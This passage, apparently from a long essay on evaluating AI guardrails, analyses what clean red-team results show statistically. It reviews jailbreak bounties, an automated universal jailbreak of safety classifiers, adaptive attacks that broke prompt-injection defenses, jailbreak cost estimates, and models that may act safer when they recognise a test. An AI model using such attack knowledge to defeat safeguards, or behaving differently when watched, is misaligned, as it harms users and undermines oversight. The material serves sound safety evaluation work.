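| Cuts the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

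The row an official needs depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the official should wait until the odds that it is unsafe are no more than 1 in 100. An official who starts from even odds needs the last row to get there. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough at 1% but far too few at 0.1%.

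For rare enough harms, testers cannot run a large enough set of prompts. Kaur supposes that they can manage at most 100,000 independent prompts. If the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000, a clean result on all of them cannot even halve the odds. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate for help with biological or chemical weapons is that low, since nobody has good figures for it. If it is, Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger prompt sets and look for other kinds of evidence. The boundary depends on how many prompts developers can run, and with a million independent prompts it would be one in 720,000.

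Kaur wrote the paper partly to answer people who dismiss safety tests as worthless, and it shows that a clean result can be strong evidence about common failures. Kaur calculates that at an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. Both results are evidence that the model is acceptable, because an unsafe model would give about five harmful answers and an acceptable one between two and three, so even one is fewer than expected. This reasoning makes sense for counting everyday lapses, but it would be a strange way to treat a universal jailbreak, where a single reproducible success proves that the guardrails have a serious hole.

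The sample sizes also depend on the comparison Kaur chose. If the acceptable model almost never gave harmful help, instead of half as often, testers would need only about half as many prompts. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983, and that the harm rates are assumptions because developers have published few real ones.

### When the trial is a whole campaign

Expert red-teamers read each answer and use it to choose the next attack, so their prompts are not independent trials. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each building on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start from scratch, without knowing what the first person learned.

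Ignoring this makes a clean result look much better than it is. Trajectory Labs sent Claude Fable 5.1 over 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. Dividing 3 by 6,500 would suggest a ceiling of 0.05%, but that number has no clear meaning because all the requests belonged to one campaign. Counting campaigns gives a much humbler result. OpenAI reported that four outside firms had found no jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra that met its criteria. If those were four independent trials, the exact version of the rule gives a ceiling of 53%, so about half of all similar campaigns might succeed. (The shortcut 3/*n* is too rough for such a small number.)

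One clean campaign can still be strong evidence, depending on how often the team breaks inadequate systems and how often it breaks adequate ones. If a team tests 200 systems, half of them inadequate, and breaks 90% of the inadequate ones and 10% of the adequate ones, 100 systems will have clean results. Ten of those are inadequate, so a clean campaign cuts the chance that a system is inadequate from 50% to 10%. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would have to contain roughly 4,400 to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%.

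Suppose the team also breaks 85% of the adequate systems. Only 25 systems survive, 10 of which are inadequate, so a clean result leaves a 40% chance of inadequacy. The team still breaks inadequate systems as often as before, but its failures are much less informative. Five clean campaigns of this kind, even if fully independent, would leave a 12% chance, slightly higher than the chance left by one clean campaign from the first team. Kaur made up these success rates to illustrate the point.

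Whether a red team can break an "adequate" system depends on what the developer means by "adequate". If it means that no universal jailbreak exists, nobody can find one in an adequate system, and any apparent success must be a scoring error. If it means that a break takes more resources than criminals have, expert teams with inside information may break many adequate systems. Their occasional failures are then weaker evidence that criminals would also fail than the teams' skill would suggest.

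The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. By 1972 every known tiger team had succeeded, so a member of the Anderson panel might reasonably have been 90% sure beforehand that any given system was inadequate. A clean result from the first, more discriminating team would have lowered that to 50%. Anderson's remark that such a result leaves a system's security "unknown" describes 50% fairly well, but the result would still have changed the panel member's mind a great deal.

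### Positive controls

This calculation requires knowing how often the team breaks inadequate systems. Measuring that requires a positive control, a system the testers' employer already knows to be breakable. Laboratories similarly run medical tests on samples known to contain the disease. If a test comes back negative on such a sample, they stop trusting its other negative results.

A developer could give a red team the new model mixed in with weaker ones that have a known universal jailbreak or lack one of the usual guardrails, without saying which is which. If the team broke nearly all the weaker models but not the new one, that would be evidence that the new one is harder to break. If it broke none of them, the clean result would show only that the team was weak, tired or short of time. Kaur writes that developers routinely build models that could serve as controls, but that almost none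 report how often their testing methods succeed against those models.

Testing a red team on a few controls gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. A team that breaks nine of ten could plausibly have a true rate as low as 56%. If it did, and it still broke 10% of adequate systems, a clean campaign would leave a 33% chance that the system is inadequate, rather than the 10% implied by a 90% success rate. The controls must also be about as hard to break as a realistic inadequate system, because any team could break a model with an obvious hole.

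Measuring how often a team breaks adequate systems is harder, because it requires a system already known to be adequate, which is what the test was meant to determine. The tiger teams of the 1970s had broken many commercial systems, which served as informal positive controls. But they had no system known to be secure, so nobody could say how often they would have broken one. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for this rate when nobody can estimate it, which gives a cautious value for the evidence.

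Comparing a new model with a control can also mislead if the new model can recognize a test. It may behave more safely than usual during testing while the control behaves normally. The team's success against the control would then make its failure against the new model seem to prove more than it does.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The rule of three assumes that the prompts are independent, drawn from the right population, and scored correctly. Guardrail tests often meet none of these conditions.

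People who write test prompts usually produce many variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one variation, it will probably refuse others from the same template, so each of them adds little information. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ measures how similar the results are within a group. With groups of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 520 AdvBench prompts would count as about 150 independent ones. The ceiling on the failure rate would then rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

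Sampling several answers to each prompt can also inflate the count. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were bad. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a bad response, but not how often a user would receive one.

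Even a very large sample of independent prompts supports conclusions only about the collection it came from. If a model gives harmful answers only to prompts in one language, and the test set has none in that language, a million test prompts will not reveal the problem. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public test set with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the messages. However, most of those messages came from ordinary users, and test sets are supposed to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

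Small differences in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used the model Grok-3 to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most effective rewording. A tester who used only the original wording would have had almost no chance of getting a harmful answer.

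Scoring is the remaining weakness, because someone has to decide which answers count as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then had eight automated judges from this literature score the same answers. For one type of attack on two Llama models, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. A human annotator put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other.

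The judges all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, and 918 of those were clear failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human had marked as successes. Overall agreement can therefore be high even when the judges disagree about most of the successes. One judge found the older model more than twice as vulnerable as the newer one (4.4% against 1.9%), and another found the reverse (3.5% against 7.7%). The first difference could easily be chance, and much of the second arose because that judge flagged refusals for mentioning bombs.

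The rule of three also gives a weaker bound when the judge misses successful attacks. The first of those two judges missed 21 of the 48 that the human marked. If it missed the same share in a clean run of 520 prompts, the ceiling on the true harm rate would rise from 0.57% to about 1%. Careful testers could make this fairly small correction by checking a sample of answers by hand. The correction would be much larger if the judge consistently missed one kind of harm, as this one did with misinformation.

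Wan and colleagues tested only two older open models, and the first author supplied all the human labels. Other people might have labeled some responses differently. All eight judges scored a second type of attack as far more successful than the first, so the choice of judge matters most when attacks rarely succeed, as with a well-guarded model.

### The limits engineers found in 1993

Engineers building software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced the problem of rare failures much earlier. The requirement they most often quoted for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. It officially excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought this exemption unreasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would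 still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Suppose a program runs for a time *t* without failing. By one calculation, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that it runs for a further time *s* without failing at *t*/(*t* + *s*). This is one half when *s* equals *t*, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for a billion more hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

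An observer may have reasons besides the test to trust the program. Littlewood and Strigini show that if testers can run it for only 1,000 hours and want an even chance that it will then run for a million hours without failure, they must essentially believe it will do so before they start, so the test adds very little. They looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief, including a developer's record with earlier products. Under similar assumptions, a method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* has an expected success rate of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 88% after six successes in a row. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough to justify the belief.

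Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

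Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could fix bugs as they appeared and predict future reliability from the rate of improvement. Using data from an earlier experiment, they projected that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs from one program to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testers quickly find the bugs that cause frequent failures, but the remaining bugs cause so few failures that testers hardly ever see them. Penetrate and patch has the same weakness, even when every patch works.

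These calculations are somewhat less discouraging for language models, because a test prompt takes seconds and developers can run many copies of a model at once. By the rule of three, they would need three billion clean prompts to put the harm rate below one in a billion, which would be expensive but wouldn't take 114 years. Guardrails also may not need to be that reliable if an attacker needs many harmful answers to do serious damage.

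Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noting that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the test equipment and the program that decided whether each answer was right. For a language model, that program is the judge. If the model gives harmful help once in a billion prompts, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every harmful answer. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed limit on what testing can show. They had argued that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and that engineers should design systems that are easier to test.

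### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

The rule of three counts all failed attacks equally, so it leaves out the information in near misses, where the model almost complied. Researchers have tried to use that information to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, first measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that doesn't produce the behavior in a test may have a probability of one in a million or one in ten. They then take the ten highest probabilities in the test set and see how quickly they rise toward the top. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events, suggests that these values should lie close to a straight line on a suitable scale. Extending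 the line gives a forecast of the highest probabilities in a much larger set of prompts.

Suppose, for illustration, that the most dangerous of 100 prompts has about a one in 9 million chance of getting past the guardrails, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 3,000 chance. The natural logarithm of the probability has halved, from −16 to −8. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the most dangerous of 10,000 will have a 1.8% chance, and the most dangerous of 100,000 will have a 14% chance. Testers who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly report a clean result, yet they could use this pattern to forecast that 100,000 prompts would include one with a serious chance of success.

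To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then compared forecasts from small samples with the results in larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler statistical model's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The method's average error was still a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

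Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because researchers can calculate that without generating many answers. In a smaller experiment closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. A forecast that is wrong a quarter of the time is useful as a warning, but a developer could hardly use it to certify guardrails.

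Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, and Angell and colleagues found a method that takes less. They alter a copy of the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from that copy, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model would be to produce it. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer could use it but most outside testers could not. It still relies on an automated judge. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring such estimates that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which suits safety work because a low estimate gives false reassurance.

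All these forecasts extrapolate from the test prompts to more prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assumed that both sets of prompts came from the same source and that attackers did not adapt their prompts to the model. They tested forecasts only on sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the original sample, though they expected the method to work at greater scales.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecasts can fail even when the source stays the same. Using real user messages that a filter had marked as toxic, they forecast how likely a model would be to begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60.

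One cause of such errors is a dangerous type of prompt that is too rare to appear in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation in a game where a model must not reveal a password. About one prompt in 300 was of an especially effective type. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The highest scores in the small set came from ordinary prompts, and extrapolating from them did not reveal the more effective type. A red team that has never come across a certain type of jailbreak has the same problem, however carefully it measures its near misses.

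Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that if a model's behavior on common prompts is a poor guide to its behavior on rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for that. They propose instead training the model so that its worst failures fall on the line. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. They tested the trained models only on the types of prompt used in training, so they haven't shown that the method can help with a type of jailbreak nobody has thought of.

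## Why a red team does not stand in for all attackers

Every red team has its own habits and gaps in knowledge, so one team's failure to break a guardrail doesn't show that another would fail. The best public evidence of how much this matters comes from Anthropic's classifiers, because several groups attacked successive versions of them and the company published many of the results.

### A bounty and a public demo

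Anthropic first ran a bounty on a prototype. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), 800 people applied and the company invited 405 based on their free time, experience and ethical judgment. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

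Participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine contained answers to more than six. The questions varied greatly in difficulty, and only four reports had an answer to the hardest one, compared with over 30 for the easiest. When a jailbreak must work on every question to count as universal, a red team can report finding none even if a jailbreak failed on only one hard question.

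One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how engineers had connected the classifier to the model, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The company didn't count this as a classifier failure. That was fair for a study of classifiers, but a real attacker would still have gotten the answers.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to sell. Anthropic then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that 4.4% of 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against the new version, compared with 86% against the model without classifiers. Anthropic concluded that the new version was about as robust as the prototype.

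On February 3, 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a demo to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in detail. By Anthropic's count, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, called another's jailbreak borderline, and ruled that the remaining two did not meet the contest's definition.

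The second crowd's greater success doesn't show that it was better, because other differences between the two tests could explain it. The groups spent similar amounts of time, but they attacked different systems. Anthropic doesn't specify in its post which classifiers the demo used, though the focus on chemical weapons suggests the newer, more permissive ones. The demo also had an automated grader that told people immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while most bounty participants got feedback once, before a single retry. Still, both the clean result on the prototype and the test on 10,000 artificial prompts were poor guides to the system that replaced the prototype.

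Luck probably played a part as well. Only one of the 339 participants, a team of two, found the universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had admitted a random 183 of them, the number active in the earlier bounty, it would have had a 46% chance of leaving that team out and reporting no universal jailbreak on the same system. Money may also have mattered. The demo began without prizes, and Anthropic announced rewards of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, a few days before anyone succeeded.

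### Same classifiers, different attackers

A footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison, because bounty participants and outside experts attacked the same system. The system was an intermediate design for the next generation of classifiers. Bounty participants sent it 569,000 queries and found five serious vulnerabilities but no universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and, according to the footnote, "substantial effort". A weaker system can't explain the difference, since the target was the same. However, the footnote doesn't give the experts' hours, and they may have worked much longer than any one bounty participant.

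The paper covers four designs, each tested with eight target questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as a universal jailbreak if it got answers to all eight.

| Design | Queries in the bounty | Serious vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
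| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty, some by outside experts |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Anthropic announced the production version, which uses internal probes, in January 2026. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and Cunningham and colleagues call the results the strongest of any system they evaluated. It had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities per query, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability and the fewest queries of any system. If the production version had been as weak as the two-stage cascade, testers would still have found at most one serious vulnerability in a test of this size about 48% of the time.

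The same calculation applies to universal jailbreaks. Testers found four in the previous generation, and at that rate 198,000 queries would have produced none about 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because they treat queries as independent, which they aren't. Even so, a clean result from a test of this size could not reliably distinguish the new classifiers from the old ones. Anthropic had other reasons to expect an improvement, including better performance on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming.

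Attackers can also use automation. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a fully automated attack that had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers and for one of the classifiers protecting OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard in its bounty program. AISI identified its target as the defense that had "withstood" 3,700 hours of human red teaming with only one fully successful attack. That evidently refers to the demo, so the same defense could equally be described as one that the public broke within a week.

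The announcement doesn't establish that the January 2026 version would have been broken too, and both companies have since developed countermeasures. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted in June that the company still reported no universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos. Trajectory Labs later found none in Claude Fable 5.1, which uses the same basic design. This record is better than the first generation's, but AISI's team wrote in February that it had jailbroken every model it had tested. It also wrote that some guardrails now took much more time and expertise to break. When a team always succeeds eventually, the time it needs is more informative than whether it succeeds.

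### Twelve defenses and the attacks they had not met

The classifiers at least faced people who were trying to beat them. Many published defenses have faced only a fixed list of old attacks, or automated attacks designed for other targets. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations tested 12 recent defenses against attackers who adapt. For each defense, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it to that defense. They used automated attacks that adjusted after each failure, and gave them plenty of computing power. They also ran a public competition with more than 500 human participants.

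Only two of the defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The others protect against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against the user's interests.

| How the defense works | Defense | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or rearranges instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
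| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tried |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters text with a separate detector | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check the attacker can't see | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
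| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

Most of these defenses originally had reported attack success rates near zero. On a standard set of fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. Those measurements were accurate for attacks that already existed, but some of those attacks resembled the examples that developers had used to build the defenses. A low score on such a test may show only that the developers had prepared for the kinds of attacks it contains.

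On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, as a group, succeeded in every scenario. A scenario counted as broken if any one participant broke it, so a developer who had hired only a handful of them might have seen some of the same defenses hold.

The paper provides less evidence about how much an attack would cost a criminal. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken at all, assuming attackers with large computing budgets. Some of their automated attackers could also see a detector's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. The researchers acknowledge that even a weak filter helps stop unsophisticated attackers. Their results show that these defenses are not robust, but a developer could still argue that one of the defenses makes attacks too expensive for a novice.

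### A price for one set of techniques

For its leaderboard, FAR.AI tests 1,000 random and 500 expert-chosen combinations of known techniques on each model to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In July 2026 its testers found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that an attacker could find one that worked in every field tested on Grok 4.5 for $58, or one for cyberattacks alone for $24. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is less than $300. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

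The figures for the weaker models are more reliable. FAR.AI's testers had working jailbreaks for them, and anyone with the same tools could presumably find others at about the same price. The $14,000 is only a lower bound for someone who searches in the same way. By the rule of three, 1,000 random failures are consistent with up to one combination in 333 being a universal jailbreak. With over 100 million possible combinations, anywhere from zero to 300,000 might still work.

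The experts' failure on Fable 5 and Sol with 500 chosen combinations is somewhat better evidence than the same number of random failures, because expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold for some models. But the experts were choosing from one pool of techniques, and FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back.

A technique from outside the pool could cost far more or far less than $14,000. AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330 to run, but that figure is for an earlier system and excludes months of research by specialists.

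### Attackers improve

A clean result also becomes less informative with time, because attackers get better. Network security provided an example in December 2026. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where it can safely test how well AI models carry out attacks. That April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

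On most ranges, the designers plant a route that a good enough attacker can find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest range, Zero Energy, as a company network that had no planted route and whose design had been through threat modeling and a security review.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the test without human help in every run they completed. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs.

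If a company with a network like this had hired Sol as its penetration tester, it would have received a clean result, and it could have repeated the test several times to be sure. Although accurate about Sol's abilities, that result would have been a very bad prediction of what Astra would do a few months later. Repeating a test with the same attacker helps rule out bad luck, but it doesn't show what a better attacker would find. The design review had evidently missed a way through as well, although reviewing a design is different from trying to break in.

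Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the NCSC urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments, even though nothing in their networks had changed.

Zero Energy is a network, so Astra's success there doesn't show that it could also break a language model's guardrails. But developers already use AI models to attack guardrails, and if last year's model found no way through, that result has the same weakness as Sol's. AISI also turned off the models' own cyber guardrails for the test. The public would have to get past those guardrails to get this kind of help from Astra, so a jailbreak is now considerably more useful to an attacker than it was in the spring.

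Developers can keep their results more current by repeating tests whenever a stronger attacking model appears. If a new attack succeeds, it could be because attackers have improved or because the guardrails have changed. Developers could tell which by keeping the old version of the guardrails and testing it again.

### What testers lack

Some attacks take longer to find than a test allows. Bounty participants found only one universal jailbreak for Anthropic's exchange classifier, and its finder reported spending 100 hours on it. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours in total testing Fable 5.1. The systems differ, but a test of that length would probably have missed a flaw that took 100 hours to find.

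Pay affects who takes part and when they stop. Anthropic's first bounty paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. People who could earn more elsewhere had little financial reason to join, whereas a spy agency pays its staff whether or not they find anything. The rules also rewarded participants as soon as the answers they obtained had half the detail of an unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks if the company had given them a reason to continue.

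The bounty also selected for honest participants, since Anthropic could hardly have invited people it considered dangerous. The participants therefore differed from the attackers they stood in for. The company also chose questions whose answers would not be dangerous to reveal. Those questions varied so much in difficulty that the guardrails might have done better or worse on truly dangerous ones.

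Secrecy keeps testers from learning from one another. AISI withheld the code and some details of its automated attack, and FAR.AI kept some of its techniques private. Both had good reason, but a contractor hired to test the next model may know none of those methods. Outsiders face the same problem in judging the results. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, AISI's Xander Davies said that the subject is hard to follow from outside because system cards, academic papers and social media posts suggest different conclusions.

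Developers often change the guardrails after the test. In an extreme case, Anthropic ran a bounty on a prototype, then replaced it with a system that refused far fewer requests. A customer who reads about thousands of hours of red teaming needs to know how many of those hours went into testing the version on sale.

A model that recognizes a test may also refuse requests that it would grant to an ordinary user. Everyone in Anthropic's demo asked about the same eight topics, and a pattern like that could reveal a test. This problem mainly affects the model's own refusals, because a separate classifier applies the same threshold to everyone unless it learned the test questions during training. Developers can reduce the risk by making tests resemble ordinary use and checking whether refusal rates differ between the two.

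### What testers have that attackers lack

Developers can argue, with good reason, that red teams have important advantages over real attackers, so guardrails that withstand red teams should do even better in real use. Anthropic described its system's architecture to the bounty participants and told them which of their answers had passed. It also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week-long demo, whereas on a real service it could have watched for suspicious users and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

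A red team's largest advantage over real attackers may be its freedom from account bans. AISI's automated attack needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The accounts it used for the OpenAI test were exempt from bans, and AISI expects that a standard account sending so many flagged requests would probably lose access. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but would have to obtain them and avoid detection by monitoring that looks for patterns across accounts, which AISI recommends as a defense. The attack's success therefore shows that the classifiers could be broken, but leaves open whether a criminal could have defeated the service's defenses as a whole.

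Because a red team has these advantages, its failure to find a jailbreak is more informative, and finding one is less alarming. If a team with inside knowledge, instant feedback and no fear of bans cannot find a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, a novice with an ordinary account is unlikely to find one in a weekend. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker with different advantages. A foreign intelligence service might know less about the classifiers than a bounty participant did but still succeed, because it can pay specialists for years and use a technique that no tester has seen.

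Some of the red teamers' advantages also depend on the subject. Anthropic points out that its automated grader gave demo participants feedback on the model's answers, which a real weapon-maker could get only by following the instructions. This is a big advantage in chemistry, where a mistake can waste weeks of work or injure the attacker. It is a much smaller one in cyberattacks. Someone who asks for an exploit can run the code on their own computer and see within minutes whether it works, which is at least as good a check as Anthropic's grader.

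In assessing its own attack, AISI notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist people with less skill, time and money than AISI's team had. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help, so few novices could have built it in February 2026. Many more could have used a finished version, which is one reason AISI didn't release the code.

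## What evaluation criteria and formal proof achieved

When the Air Force canceled Schell's kernel program in 1976, the Pentagon still lacked a computer that people with different clearances could safely share. It had been paying research contractors to develop one. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, who had managed computer security research for the Pentagon's research agency, steered the Defense Department toward ordinary computer manufacturers instead. *New vistas on info-system security* describes the bargain the two sides reached in late 1980. Manufacturers would develop secure operating systems at their own expense, and the government would evaluate them for free. If a product passed, its manufacturer could sell it to government agencies without further qualification.

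The bargain required written criteria for passing. In 1981 the government set up an evaluation center at the NSA, with Schell as deputy director. In 1983 the center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. A revised edition became a Defense Department standard in 1985.

### From class D to class A1

The Orange Book sorted products into seven classes. Each class kept the requirements of the one below and added more:

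| Class | Name | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing; this class was for products that failed to reach a higher one |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users log in and decide who may use their files; the manufacturer documents and tests these features |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | The system records what each person does and clears old data from storage before reusing it |
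| B1 | Labeled security protection | The system labels data by classification and enforces the labels; the manufacturer supplies an informal model of the security rules |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal model of the rules, a complete description of how the protected core behaves, a search for hidden ways to leak data, and penetration testing |
| B3 | Security domains | A core that meets the reference monitor conditions, including being small enough to analyze, and a convincing argument that its description matches the model |
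| A1 | Verified design | No new features, but a mathematical specification and a proof, partly formal and partly informal, that it matches the model |

In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who can read it. From B1 upward, the system also enforces clearances, whatever the owner wants. It stops a program that has read secret data from writing to a file that people with lower clearances can read. Otherwise, a program that looked useful could copy secrets into such a file without its user noticing.

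The required evidence also differed by class. For the lowest classes, evaluators mainly had to establish that the advertised features worked, which ordinary testing can do. The manufacturer of a system in the highest classes also had to give reasons to believe that those features could not be bypassed.

Even at A1, the proof covered only the design. Drafts of the Orange Book included a class A2, which would have extended the proof to the source code. The final version moved this idea to a speculative section called "beyond A1", as doubts grew about whether anyone could verify a program as large as a kernel. Fewer than 200 people had the skills to verify code, and on one early project, trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines per working day. At that rate, one specialist would need 7 to 20 years to verify 10,000 lines, about the size of the first kernel to reach A1.

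Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built a leading program for checking proofs, thought it was a travesty to rely on proofs about designs, because one team could write the code while another proved theorems about a specification that the code did not follow. Something like this had happened on a military network project, where the programmers finished first and the mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from the code. Peter Neumann, who worked on secure systems at the research institute SRI, thought design proofs were sensible. He argued that a proof about code is useless if the specification is wrong, and that the main benefit of trying to prove a design correct is finding its flaws.

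### Penetration testing as a check

Although Schell helped write the Orange Book, it still used tiger teams, requiring penetration testing for classes B2, B3 and A1. Testers had to understand the system thoroughly and study its design documents and code as well as attack it. The manufacturer had to correct every flaw they found, and the testers then had to confirm that the corrections worked and introduced no new flaws. Such retesting might have caught the hole that Honeywell opened when it repaired Multics.

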